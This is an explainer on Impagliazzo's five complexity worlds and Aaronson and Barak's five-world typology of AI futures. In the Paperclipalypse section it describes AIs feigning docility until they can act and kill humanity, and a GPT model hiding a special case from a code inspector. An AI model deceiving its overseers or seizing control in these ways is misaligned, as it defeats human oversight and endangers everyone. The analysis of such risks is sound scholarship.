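# The Five Worlds of AI: Aaronson and Barak's Typology of AI Outcomes

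## What are the five worlds of complexity theory?

In April 2023 the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sorted the possible futures of artificial intelligence into five named worlds, a format they borrowed from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo. Impagliazzo, of the University of California, San Diego, studies computational complexity, or how much computation different problems require. Nobody knows whether a large family of important problems is truly hard or only looks hard. The answer affects what computers could ever do and whether anyone can keep a secret from someone with a computer. Each of Impagliazzo's worlds is a possible answer, described by what life would be like if it were true.

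Impagliazzo (1995) wrote *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* to draw researchers into an area he thought was neglected, and he called the paper "basically a propaganda piece". He recalled in Quanta Magazine's *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds* (2024) that the worlds came to him at about one in the morning while he was preparing the paper for a conference. An earlier paper had laid out the same questions with about 20 possible answers. After a few years of progress, the number was small enough that he could name them all.

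### P, NP and two kinds of hardness

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is not efficient. For n = 100, it takes about 10³⁰ steps, while an algorithm that takes n² steps needs only 10,000. P is the class of problems a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check efficiently. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* gives the example of packing suitcases. Anyone can see at a glance whether a friend has fitted everything in, but finding the arrangement may take many tries. Codebreaking is also in NP, since a codebreaker can check a guess by encrypting it and comparing the result with the intercepted message.

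Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, mainly because so many problems in NP have no known efficient algorithm despite many attempts to find one. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and an efficient algorithm for any one of them would yield efficient algorithms for all of NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true.

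P versus NP is a question about the worst case. De Haan (2026), in *Average-case complexity and Impagliazzo’s Five Worlds*, defines worst-case running time as the maximum over all inputs of a given size, so a problem can count as hard because of rare inputs that nobody ever encounters. A problem is hard on average if it is hard on typical inputs drawn from some distribution. Impagliazzo also requires that some efficient procedure can generate the inputs, because something has to produce the inputs people face.

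Leonid Levin, who founded the theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s, counted a problem as easy on average if some algorithm solves it in a running time T for which the mean of some positive power, T^ε, grows no faster than in proportion to the input length n. An example from Impagliazzo shows why it isn't enough for the mean of T itself to grow like a power of n. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on nearly every input and 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 1/2ⁿ of them. Its mean running time is about n + 1. But if a later stage of the computation squares the running time, which is harmless in worst-case theory, the mean rises above 2ⁿ.

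Impagliazzo thinks there is a better reason for this definition, and his worlds depend on it. He pictures one person posing problems and another solving them. If a problem is easy on average in Levin's sense, a poser who samples at random for an instance that takes the solver T steps needs at least some fixed power of T steps to find it, so his advantage is at most polynomial.

### One-way functions and public keys

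A cipher needs average-case hardness, because a code that an enemy can break on most messages is worthless. Hardness alone is not enough, because legitimate users also have to know something that eavesdroppers cannot work out. Cryptographers therefore need hard puzzles, which Impagliazzo describes in the Quanta interview as problems designed with an answer in mind. Someone who poses a problem of another kind may not know the answer.

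The tool for making such puzzles is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. The usual candidate is multiplication of primes. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) uses the example of 6,547 and 7,079. Multiplying them by hand takes 16 small multiplications and some addition, and the product is 46,346,213. Someone who has only the product and tries dividing it by each odd number from 3 upwards reaches 6,547 on the 3,273rd attempt. A computer does that in an instant, but each digit added to the primes makes the search about ten times longer and the multiplication only slightly longer. Cleverer factoring methods exist, but no published method for ordinary computers is efficient when both primes are large.

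De Haan formally defines f as one-way if every efficient randomized algorithm, given f(x) for a random x of length n, finds a matching input with a probability that, as n grows, eventually drops below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. The matching input need not be x itself; it can be any x′ with f(x′) = f(x). Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because checking a proposed x′ is easy, and if P = NP, finding one would be easy too.

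With one-way functions, two people who already share a short secret key can exchange messages safely. Public-key cryptography lets people do this without sharing a secret beforehand. In the RSA system, the best-known example, the receiver publishes the product of two large primes and keeps the primes private. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can readily decrypt it. Impagliazzo treats public-key cryptography more generally, as the task of agreeing on a secret with a stranger over a channel that everybody can hear.

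### Gauss and his teacher

The story goes that a schoolmaster told his class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss answered 5,050 almost at once. Impagliazzo wrote a mock sequel in which the teacher becomes obsessed with humiliating the boy by finding a problem he cannot solve. The teacher is called Professor Grouse in the paper and Büttner in *Five Worlds*, an undergraduate lecture by Brunelle (2024). Grouse must be able to show the class the right answer afterwards, so he can only use problems whose solutions are easy to verify, which are the problems in NP.

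Impagliazzo also simplifies by assuming that if an algorithm exists, the inhabitants of the world know it, and by not asking whether an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useful. De Haan points out that the five cases are therefore not strictly exhaustive. A world where satisfiability is in P but the fastest algorithm takes about n¹⁰⁰ steps would fit none of them, and he classifies it as "weirdland".

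### Algorithmica

In Algorithmica, P = NP or something equally useful is true, such as that fast randomized algorithms solve every problem in NP. Grouse does worse at stumping Gauss than he did in real life, because Gauss can convert any method Grouse would use to show the class that his answer is correct into a method of finding that answer.

Impagliazzo says computing would look like science fiction. A chip designer could state a criterion and get the optimal layout. A programmer could describe the output she wants and leave the compiler to produce it. Computers would find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write the proof down. Much of artificial intelligence would also become trivial, because a computer could learn a human expert's skill by finding the simplest program that reproduces examples of the expert's work. It could learn English grammar this way from correct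 and incorrect sentences alone, provided that the procedure people use is simple.

In Algorithmica, nobody could use mathematics to keep a secret. The learning method that copies an expert could also copy a cipher from a few samples of plain and encrypted text. It could also mimic the online behaviour of any person or machine, so people would have to identify one another by physical measurements that are hard to forge. Any file accessible over an insecure line would in effect be public.

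A proof that P = NP might have milder results than this, because the algorithm could be far too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, says in Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

### Heuristica

In Heuristica, some instances of NP problems are intractable, but NP problems are easy on average for any distribution of inputs that someone can efficiently generate. Finding the hard instances is therefore itself intractable. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that would take Gauss a month.

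Impagliazzo doubts that Heuristica would feel just like Algorithmica, even though the problems in ordinary life are not chosen to be as hard as possible. The time to solve a problem in Heuristica can depend on the time it took to think the problem up, and new problems grow out of earlier solutions. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. If the first problem takes time T to think up, it takes 2T to solve. The second problem has then taken 3T to reach, and it takes another 6T to solve. The total time roughly triples with every round, so after a short chain of problems, the next one would take too long for anyone to solve.

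He also works through an example from chip design, finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function. In Algorithmica, the designer can build a fast test of whether a circuit computes the function correctly, then search for the smallest circuit that passes. In Heuristica, the test works on most circuits, but it may fail on the rare minimal ones the designer is looking for.

Secrecy is no easier to achieve than in Algorithmica. Legitimate users could try to protect themselves by spending a great deal of time finding hard problems, but an eavesdropper could solve those problems in comparable time. Impagliazzo reasonably assumes that attackers will put in far more effort than users routinely do.

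### Pessiland

Impagliazzo calls Pessiland "the worst of all possible worlds". Many NP problems there are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist. Grouse can easily set problems that Gauss cannot solve, but he cannot fully humiliate Gauss because he cannot solve them himself.

Suppose Grouse had a procedure that turned random bits into a hard problem and its solution. Because Pessiland has no one-way functions, Gauss can invert the function that takes those bits and outputs only the problem. He can therefore start from the problem, find random bits that produce it, rerun the procedure on them and read off a solution.

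Pessiland's inhabitants face the drawbacks of hard problems without the usual benefit of cryptography. Hard problems are plentiful, but nobody knows their answers, so they give legitimate users no advantage over an eavesdropper. Progress in computing is slow, much as it is in reality, and comes from studying one field at a time and relying on imperfect rules of thumb. A universal way of inverting functions does make a few surprising general methods possible. With it, one could learn to predict an unknown program's behavior from its inputs and outputs, or compress data almost as far as information theory allows, given knowledge of the process that produced the data.

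### Minicrypt

In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not. Grouse can finally beat Gauss by picking a secret x, computing y = f(x) for a one-way function f, and asking Gauss for any input that f maps to y. Grouse already knows one solution, but Gauss has no efficient way to find any. Kabanets and Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, show that Grouse could pose the same challenge as a satisfiability problem by writing a formula that is true only for inputs that f maps to y.

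In Minicrypt, Grouse could not use the two primes. Impagliazzo notes that a strong proof that factoring is hard on average would be enough to establish public-key cryptography, so de Haan lists factoring among the problems that have fast algorithms in Minicrypt. Grouse would need a one-way function with less structure.

Minicrypt offers almost nothing for computing. The one gain Impagliazzo can name is that one-way functions produce numbers that look random, which can replace true randomness in algorithms. Minicrypt does more for privacy. People can sign messages electronically, prove that they know a secret without revealing it, and, if they agreed on a small amount of information in advance, talk in an unbreakable private code. Two strangers who can communicate only over a public channel cannot set up such a code, and secure elections over a public channel are impossible.

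### Cryptomania

Public-key cryptography exists in Cryptomania. Grouse and his pet student can talk in class, with Gauss listening to every word, and agree on a problem that they can both answer but Gauss cannot. Grouse could even arrange for every student except Gauss to know the answer.

In Cryptomania, general-purpose algorithms are as scarce as in Minicrypt, but almost any task of secrecy is possible, at least if the public-key system is of the same kind as all known ones. A group of people can compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs, as in electronic voting and anonymous digital cash. Technology would then limit the authorities' ability to restrict privacy, and Impagliazzo expected the amount of privacy people have to become a political choice.

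He thought this world was the closest to the real one, since RSA was secure as far as anyone knew, but he did not think the case for it was strong. Every public-key system that he considered secure in 1995 relied on the difficulty of factoring or of a related problem, the discrete logarithm. People trusted that both were hard because about twenty years of attempts had not produced a fast solution, and Peter Shor had just shown that a quantum computer could solve both quickly. More candidates for secure public-key systems have appeared since. Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*, notes that in 2024 NIST published its first standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

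### Which world is the real one?

Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion, told Quanta Magazine that most cryptographers believe at least some cryptography is possible, and therefore that we live in Cryptomania or Minicrypt. The 2004 blog post *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, prompted by a reader comment from Boaz Barak, attributed the same view to computer scientists in general.

Researchers have beliefs about which of the five worlds is the real one, but no proof. Proving that it is Algorithmica would require an efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Proving that it is any of the other four would require showing that P ≠ NP and something more. Minicrypt may be the hardest to establish, because a proof would have to break every conceivable method of agreeing on a secret in public, and Impagliazzo could not see how to start one. In 2024 he found it "a little depressing" that nobody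 had eliminated a single world, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) still treats Heuristica and Pessiland as open possibilities.

On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs, produced by AI systems, of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that is roughly the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials with arithmetic operations. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result does not imply P ≠ NP and that no thorough check by independent mathematicians was yet on public record. There is also some reason to question the belief that we live in Cryptomania. Parekh quotes a Wall Street Journal report that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems and that the US National Security Agency had urged immediate upgrades, though government agencies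 saw no immediate and widespread threat. Weaknesses in particular systems would not rule out Cryptomania, however, because that would require showing that public-key cryptography is impossible.

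## What are the five worlds of AI, and how are they told apart?

In *Five Worlds of AI*, published on Aaronson's blog in April 2023, Aaronson and Barak joked that AI still lagged behind the theoretical computer science of the 1990s in one way: nobody had written an essay describing five worlds it might lead to, with whimsical names. A few days later, Barak announced the post in a short notice, *5 worlds of AI* (2023), and wished Impagliazzo a happy 60th birthday, slightly early.

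Aaronson, a computer science professor at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the theory of quantum computing for about 25 years. When the post appeared, he was spending a year at OpenAI, working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that OpenAI's offer had puzzled him. He had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000, but left it for quantum computing because he could not make clean mathematical statements about the questions that interested him. He had also stayed out of AI safety for years because researchers had neither a mathematical theory of it nor any data to test their ideas against. By 2022 they could at least experiment on real systems such as OpenAI's GPT language models, and he accepted the offer.

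Barak, of Harvard University, had helped organize a 2009 workshop on Impagliazzo's worlds. In February 2024, Aaronson reprinted the post's flowchart in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. By then, Barak was also at OpenAI, working on alignment, the effort to make the aims and conduct of AI systems match what people intend.

Aaronson and Barak hoped to ground the debate about AI risk by making the assumptions behind each scenario explicit. They gave no probabilities and did not claim that the list was complete. They had picked extreme cases, and they thought the real future might be a mixture of the worlds, match none of them, or move from one to another. The lack of probabilities fits Aaronson's doubts about his own ability to forecast. He told Filan that he could not predict what his own small field would discover in the next few years.

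### Three yes-or-no questions

The flowchart has three questions. The first is whether AI will fizzle. If it does, the other two do not apply. If it does not, the second question is whether civilization will recognizably continue. Whatever the answer, the third is whether the result will be good.

| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilization recognizably continue? | Is the result good? |
|---|---|---|---|
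| AI-Fizzle | Yes | – | – |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | No |
| Singularia | No | No | Yes |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | No |

Futurama and AI-Dystopia are the continuing worlds, and Singularia and Paperclipalypse are the transformed worlds.

A commenter on the post, using the name Malcolm S, redrew the scheme as a graph with the amount of change on one axis, from 0 to 2, and its value on the other, from −2 to +2. AI-Fizzle is at (0, 0), Futurama at (1, +1), AI-Dystopia at (1, −1), Singularia at (2, +2) and Paperclipalypse at (2, −2). The first two questions are about how much AI changes the world, and the third is about whether the change is for the better. Aaronson and Barak give a sense of each change's size by comparing it with something that has already happened.

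### AI-Fizzle

In AI-Fizzle, progress in AI stalls fairly soon. AI still replaces or assists some human workers and raises productivity, and Aaronson and Barak distinguish this significant impact from a "cryptocurrency fizzle". But AI disappoints people who expected another industrial revolution, and nobody remembers the 21st century as the century of AI. Both its benefits and its harms are limited.

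Aaronson and Barak compare the possibility that AI fizzles to what happened with nuclear power. People were thrilled by nuclear power's seemingly limitless potential, but decades later most of it remains unrealized. Many would blame politics more than engineering, so Aaronson and Barak ask whether governments could make AI fizzle too, and leave the question open. They also give a technical explanation. If the data and computation that AI requires rise steeply with each gain in performance and reliability, AI may not be worth using in many fields, and people will remain more reliable and use less energy in most jobs. An AI worth far more than the resources needed to build and run it might then always be a couple of decades away, like nuclear fusion.

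In the comments Aaronson added a second possible obstacle, a shortage of training data. Companies were already training their models on almost the whole public internet. Extra computing power might never get a model beyond recombining the ideas it had found there, and an AI that could discover revolutionary science might need a different approach. He wasn't sure of this, because GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, seemed to show that more computation could extract more understanding from the same amount of data, and nobody knew what the limit was. Some of his friends thought AI-Fizzle so unlikely that they would have left it out.

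### Futurama

In Futurama, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the scientific, industrial or information revolutions, but no larger. AI systems do many of the tasks of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, and in some fields they do them better than any human. They pass the Turing test, meaning that people cannot tell them from humans in conversation. They also prove hard theorems and produce entertainment and deepfakes.

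People get used to all this, as they got used to losing to computers at chess. They still use AI as a tool, and only a few fringe thinkers treat it as sentient. Most people feel no more inferior to their AI than to a car that can outrun them. Aaronson and Barak expect people to attribute human qualities to AI less over time, as happened with computers. Some people use AI for harm, as with earlier technologies, but on the whole it does a great deal of good. It helps reduce poverty and gives more people access to food, healthcare, education and economic opportunity.

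Futurama also has a safety problem. Human negligence or malice causes the vast majority of failures, but some systems may be so complex that engineers do best to model them as potential adversaries. Responsible developers would keep such a system within an "operating envelope" that limits the damage it could do if it turned against them. For example, a bank might let an AI system approve payments only up to a fixed sum. So Futurama doesn't require anyone to have shown that every AI system is trustworthy.

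Futurama is named after an animated television comedy set in the year 3000. Readers objected that the show's Earth is not a very nice place, since Richard Nixon's head rules it and a killer robot Santa attacks at Christmas. Aaronson replied that it was clearly not a dystopia either, and that its society, politics and economy seemed a lot like our own.

### AI-Dystopia

AI-Dystopia has much the same technology as Futurama and is compared to the same historical changes, but here the change is clearly for the worse. Governments and private companies use AI to watch people on a much greater scale. Huge numbers of people lose their jobs while a tiny elite gets richer, and AI entrenches existing inequalities and biases.

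AI also removes what Aaronson and Barak call a central tool against oppression, people's ability to refuse or subvert orders. They do not expand on this, but presumably a tyrant needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can stop him if enough of them refuse to cooperate. A tyrant with obedient machines would not need these people. The danger exists even if the AI has no bad intentions and only follows orders.

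Aaronson and Barak accept that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. People already disagree similarly about the present. Some emphasize that technological civilization has lifted billions of people out of poverty, while others see a capitalist dystopia in the inequality and suffering that remain.

A commenter proposed dividing AI-Dystopia in two. In one version, fake news and deepfakes destroy trust in institutions until democracies can no longer act. In the other, governments use AI to monitor and censor their citizens. He thought the first worried mainly the left and the second mainly the right. Aaronson agreed that AI-Dystopia was the most politically loaded of the five worlds and that people could give it opposite political slants. He suspected that those who predict it usually believe society is already a dystopia because the wrong people hold too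 much power. On that view, AI matters because it could make those people even more powerful.

### Singularia

In 2023, more capable AI systems required ever more data and computation. This limit no longer holds in either of the transformed worlds. In Singularia, AI systems get stronger at an increasing pace without needing data, hardware or energy from humans. Through recursive self-improvement, they increase their own intellectual abilities, partly by developing new science. They also pursue goals in the physical world, whether by design or by accident.

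The AIs are superintelligent, meaning they far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual domain. Aaronson and Barak compare them to an alien civilization, or to a new species that is to us as we were to *Homo erectus*, because no invention is a good comparison.

The AIs behave like "benevolent gods". They solve humanity's material problems and provide unlimited abundance, presumably including virtual-reality adventures on request. Aaronson and Barak joke that the AIs might instead find that humans need some conflict and put everyone in a simulation of Twitter in 2020. They do not say why the AIs would be kind. Their kindness could result from careful design or be a by-product of their human origins.

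### Paperclipalypse

Paperclipalypse starts from the same kind of superintelligence but ends in human extinction. The AIs may be hostile to people, or indifferent and kill them as a side effect of something else. They do not develop a morality comparable to ours or conclude that a diversity of species, including humans, might be useful to them in the long run. Aaronson and Barak compare this outcome to the fate of the Neanderthals, who disappeared after encountering *Homo sapiens*.

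Paperclipalypse is named after a stock example in AI safety, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual telling, events move much faster than they did for the Neanderthals. An AI with a strong but peculiar goal calculates in milliseconds that killing everyone would best serve that goal, and then kills them. Barak stressed in the comments that this was the standard depiction and not the only way it could happen.

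In Paperclipalypse, AIs that are not yet ready to act pretend to be the docile tools of Futurama and wait. People could not tell the early years of Paperclipalypse from Futurama by watching how the systems behaved. There might also be no smaller disaster to warn them, such as an AI that kills a few thousand people.

Aaronson found this sudden version implausible. He told Filan that he expected the ability to deceive to develop gradually, like every other ability of AI systems, so that people would see clumsy attempts long before dangerous ones. For example, someone had asked a GPT model to write a sorting program that treated the number five differently from all other numbers without an inspector noticing. The model wrote a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five, which Aaronson thought was about the level of a preschooler. He said that if AI did jump straight from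 such attempts to flawless plotting, he would tend to agree with the pessimists that humanity was doomed.

In the comments on the post, he did not commit to either of the transformed worlds. He said he could switch between a fairly optimistic view of superintelligence and a very dark one, just as one can see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit.

### Sorting an invented future

The descriptions are vivid enough that most people could match a pure case to its world. A less tidy future is harder. Suppose that the world of 2045 has these six features:

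1. AI systems do most of what doctors, lawyers and engineers did in 2023, at a tenth of the cost.
2. AI systems design their own successors, but people own and power the data centers.
3. The world economy grows by 8% a year.
4. Half of all adults have no paid work and live on a public stipend, which buys more than the average wage did in 2023.
5. Robots and drones do most police and military work, under the orders of elected governments.
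6. Legislators nearly always adopt the policies that AI systems recommend.

It seems clear that AI has not fizzled. Barak suggested in the comments that changes in GDP might help distinguish between AI-Fizzle, the two continuing worlds and the two transformed ones, and he linked to a graph of world GDP's growth rate. An economy growing at 8% a year doubles about every nine years, compared with about every 23 years at 3%, which is closer to the rate of recent decades.

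Barak named no thresholds, though, and the answer would be less clear if growth were 4% and AI did only a third of professional work. *AI-Fizzle*, an entry on the AI risk forum LessWrong, applies the term whenever AI's overall effect is smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution, which might well include the slower future. *Which AI future will we get?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, shortens the definition to AI not having "a huge impact". The slower future could have a huge impact and so not count as AI-Fizzle. Aaronson made the first question less precise still in his 2024 essay, where he wrote that language models might be as transformative as the Internet even if progress fizzled, although the information revolution is one of the benchmarks for Futurama.

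It is harder to say whether civilization recognizably continues. People in this 2045 still vote and own the machines, as one would expect if it did. But the AI systems design their successors, and Aaronson and Barak bring up self-improvement only when they describe the transformed worlds. In those worlds, the AIs also pursue their own goals and no longer depend on humans for hardware and energy. Aaronson and Barak give no rule for classifying a future that has one of these features without the others.

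Whether a future world counts as a recognizable continuation of ours depends largely on who is judging and how much change they would accept. In the post, the industrial revolution is the model for a world that continues, but in the comments Aaronson listed the steam engine, along with agriculture and the first hominids, among past "singularities", meaning events that left the world with limits totally different from the old ones. He also described the worlds as points on a continuum, where a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is effectively Paperclipalypse. His 2024 essay includes a future in which AI far surpasses human beings, never threatens them, and changes human life by perhaps as much as the last 20,000 years did, and a hunter-gatherer might not recognize the present as a continuation of his own way of life.

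In the flowchart, people are supposed to decide whether civilization continues before they judge whether the result is good, but their judgment can affect that decision. When the physicist John Preskill asked what had happened to the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about what cyborgs would be like, yet the one who thinks it would be heaven would put it in a transformed world, while the one who thinks it would be hell would put it in a continuing one.

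Suppose civilization continues in the invented 2045. An optimist would call it Futurama because doctors are cheap and the stipend is generous, while a pessimist would call it AI-Dystopia because half of all adults have no job and the robot police cannot refuse an order. Elected governments control the robots, but the pessimist could reply that a later government might send them to arrest its opponents. Aaronson and Barak require the effect of AI in Futurama to be good "on the whole", which leaves open how to weigh the stipend against the loss of police who can refuse such an order.

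The shorter definitions in the Manifold question *Which AI future will we get?* do not settle whether the invented future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Futurama means that AI "produces great advances" and AI-Dystopia means that it "produces great harm", and the invented future has some of both. The question's creator admitted that it was realistically as much an opinion poll as a prediction market.

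Three people could thus put this future in Futurama, AI-Dystopia and Singularia without disagreeing about any of its six features, so people who name different worlds may be expecting the same events. This is consistent with the scheme, since Aaronson and Barak set out to describe extremes and expected that there might be mixtures.

Some futures are hard to classify for another reason. A reader called fred asked about one in which AI systems destroy every computer chip and chip factory, then leave Earth with the rare earth minerals, stranding humanity with the technology of 1920. Neither Aaronson nor Barak answered him. AI has hardly fizzled in that case, and a civilization like that of 1920 would surely be recognizable. But fred's scenario leaves people without AI, whereas they live with it in Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two worlds where civilization recognizably continues.

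Another reader, Sam, asked where the world of 2023 belonged. Software could pass a physics course, he wrote, but robots could not pick strawberries as humans can, and only a few cars drove themselves. Aaronson found this hard to answer because the categories describe the difference between the current world and a hypothetical future one. He supposed that the current world was, by definition, most similar to AI-Fizzle, but that if its most salient feature was the rate of progress, it was perhaps most similar to Futurama or AI-Dystopia, "depending on your politics". His answer implies that the classification depends on when it is made, since a change that would have looked like a revolution from 2023 may look smaller from 2026.

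## How far does the analogy with complexity theory hold?

Aaronson and Barak pointed out a difference between their scheme and Impagliazzo's that limits the analogy. His worlds correspond to concrete mathematical conjectures that exclude one another, so the question is "which world have we Platonically always lived in". The effect of AI depends partly on mathematical limits too, but also on what people discover, what laws they pass and how societies respond. Laws can't affect whether one-way functions exist, but a government's decision about how far its police may use AI to watch people might be enough to turn Futurama into AI-Dystopia.

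The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because life in Impagliazzo's worlds also depends on what people have discovered. If P = NP but nobody ever finds the algorithm, banks can go on using RSA, and daily life will look like Cryptomania. Impagliazzo avoided this problem by assuming that the inhabitants know every algorithm that exists. He also set aside the possibility that algorithms are fast for some input sizes and slow for others, which would mean "bouncing us from world to world as technology advanced". He still had a clear mathematical question without these complications, whereas leaving out human choices would remove most of the difference between Futurama and AI-Dystopia.

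### Where the two fives come from

Impagliazzo's scheme is based on four statements, listed here from weakest to strongest: P ≠ NP, some NP problems are hard on average, one-way functions exist, and public-key cryptography is possible. Each one implies the one before it.

If public-key cryptography is possible, one-way functions exist. Roughly, if every function were easy to invert, an eavesdropper could work backwards from the public messages to the random choices behind them, and from those to the secret. If one-way functions exist, finding an input that such a function maps to a given output is an NP problem that is hard on average. And if some NP problem is hard on average, P ≠ NP, because an algorithm that was fast on every input would also be fast on typical ones.

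Four independent yes-or-no statements would allow 16 combinations. The implications leave only five, because when one statement is false, every stronger statement is also false.

| World | P ≠ NP | Some NP problems hard on average | One-way functions exist | Public-key cryptography possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No | No | No | No |
| Heuristica | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pessiland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
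| Minicrypt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Impagliazzo got five worlds because he chose four statements, and a fifth statement would add a sixth world. Matan Shtepel, a reader of the AI post, mentioned that researchers now also consider "Obfuscatopia", where people can scramble a program so that it still runs but reveals almost nothing about how it works. Aaronson replied that this was basically a "hyper-Cryptomania" and that one could keep subdividing each world.

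The AI scheme has three yes-or-no questions, which could give eight combinations, but it has only five worlds because the other two questions apply only if AI doesn't fizzle. That gives one world in which AI fizzles and four (2 × 2) in which it doesn't. Aaronson and Barak could also have divided fizzles into good and bad, since AI might leave behind slightly better medicine or a lot of wasted investment. They presumably didn't because the effects would be limited either way.

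The other two questions, whether civilization recognizably continues and whether the result is good, are independent of each other, at least as the post presents them. So although both schemes have five worlds, only Impagliazzo's has a chain of implications, which has given researchers something to work on.

### Trying to rule out a world

Each implication in the chain might also hold in reverse. If P ≠ NP implied that some NP problems are hard on average, Heuristica could not exist. If hardness on average implied one-way functions, Pessiland could not exist, and if one-way functions implied public-key cryptography, Minicrypt could not exist. Someone might prove any of these converses without knowing which world is the real one.

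Impagliazzo wrote that it would be wonderful to eliminate a world, "preferably the pestilent Pessiland". *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) explains that eliminating both Heuristica and Pessiland would allow the security of many cryptographic schemes to rest solely on the assumption that some NP problem is hard in the worst case. That is a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

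Some of the best-known results are about why it is difficult to rule out a world. Impagliazzo's test of whether a world is possible uses an oracle, an imaginary device that any program can consult and that answers one fixed kind of question in a single step. Many standard proofs remain valid whichever oracle programs can consult. If some oracle creates a Minicrypt, no such proof can rule out Minicrypt. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich described an oracle that does this in 1989.

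By 1995 researchers also had oracles for Algorithmica and Cryptomania. For Heuristica, Impagliazzo knew of one only under a looser definition, which lets a fast algorithm occasionally give a wrong answer. Levin's definition requires every answer to be right but lets the algorithm occasionally run for a long time. Impagliazzo did not know whether the two definitions were equivalent. He stressed that an oracle was far from a definitive answer and should not stop anyone from looking for other kinds of proof.

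Another natural way to rule out Heuristica would be to find a method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem using a solver that works only on typical instances. The method might convert a rare, difficult instance into a batch of typical ones and combine the solver's answers. In 2006, Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved that if such a method fixed all its queries before receiving any answers, NP would lie inside a class called coNP/poly. Roughly, this would mean that every logical formula with no solution had a short, checkable proof of that fact, given some fixed advice for each formula length. Most complexity theorists doubt this. The theorem does not cover methods whose later queries depend on earlier answers.

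The survey *Average-Case Complexity* discusses evidence that the existence of one-way functions cannot be based on the hardness of an NP-complete problem either. But if one-way functions exist, some of them are NP-hard to invert in the worst case, so any general argument for impossibility has to use the fact that a codebreaker's algorithm need only succeed on typical outputs.

More recent attempts start from data compression. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a million random coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. Nobody knows how hard it is to compute this length.

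In 2018 Shuichi Hirahara showed that if all NP problems are easy on average, as in Heuristica, then estimating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy even in the worst case. This is surprising because the assumption is only about typical inputs. If someone also proved that an efficient algorithm for this problem would yield efficient algorithms for all of NP, that would rule out Heuristica. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, researchers do not even know whether such an algorithm would make the rest of NP easy on average.

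Two years later, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved a corresponding result for Pessiland's other boundary. They showed that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard to compute on average. To rule out Pessiland, it would therefore be enough to show that if any NP problem is hard on average, then computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard on average.

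Hirahara made further progress in 2021 on the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that contains NP and also questions with more layers, such as whether some small circuit gives the right output for every possible input. Excluding Heuristica for NP would also exclude it for the hierarchy, so the hierarchy is a natural place to start. Hirahara proved that if all the hierarchy's problems are easy on average, they all have worst-case algorithms that take 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. Ignoring the constant in the exponent, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length 1,000, which is still far from efficient but far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps needed to search through every string of that length.

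All known proofs of Hirahara's theorem use Kolmogorov complexity, although the theorem does not mention it. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, showed that there is a reason for this. They studied two versions of a test for compressible strings. In both, an algorithm has to distinguish strings that a short program can print within t steps from strings that no program of about that length can print even under a longer time limit. The standard version raises the limit to some power of t, while the mild version only adds some power of the string's length n to t. If n is 100 and t is a million, the longer limit might be t², or a trillion steps, in the standard version and t + n², or 1,010,000 steps, in the mild one. The mild version is at least as hard, because the algorithm has to make a finer distinction.

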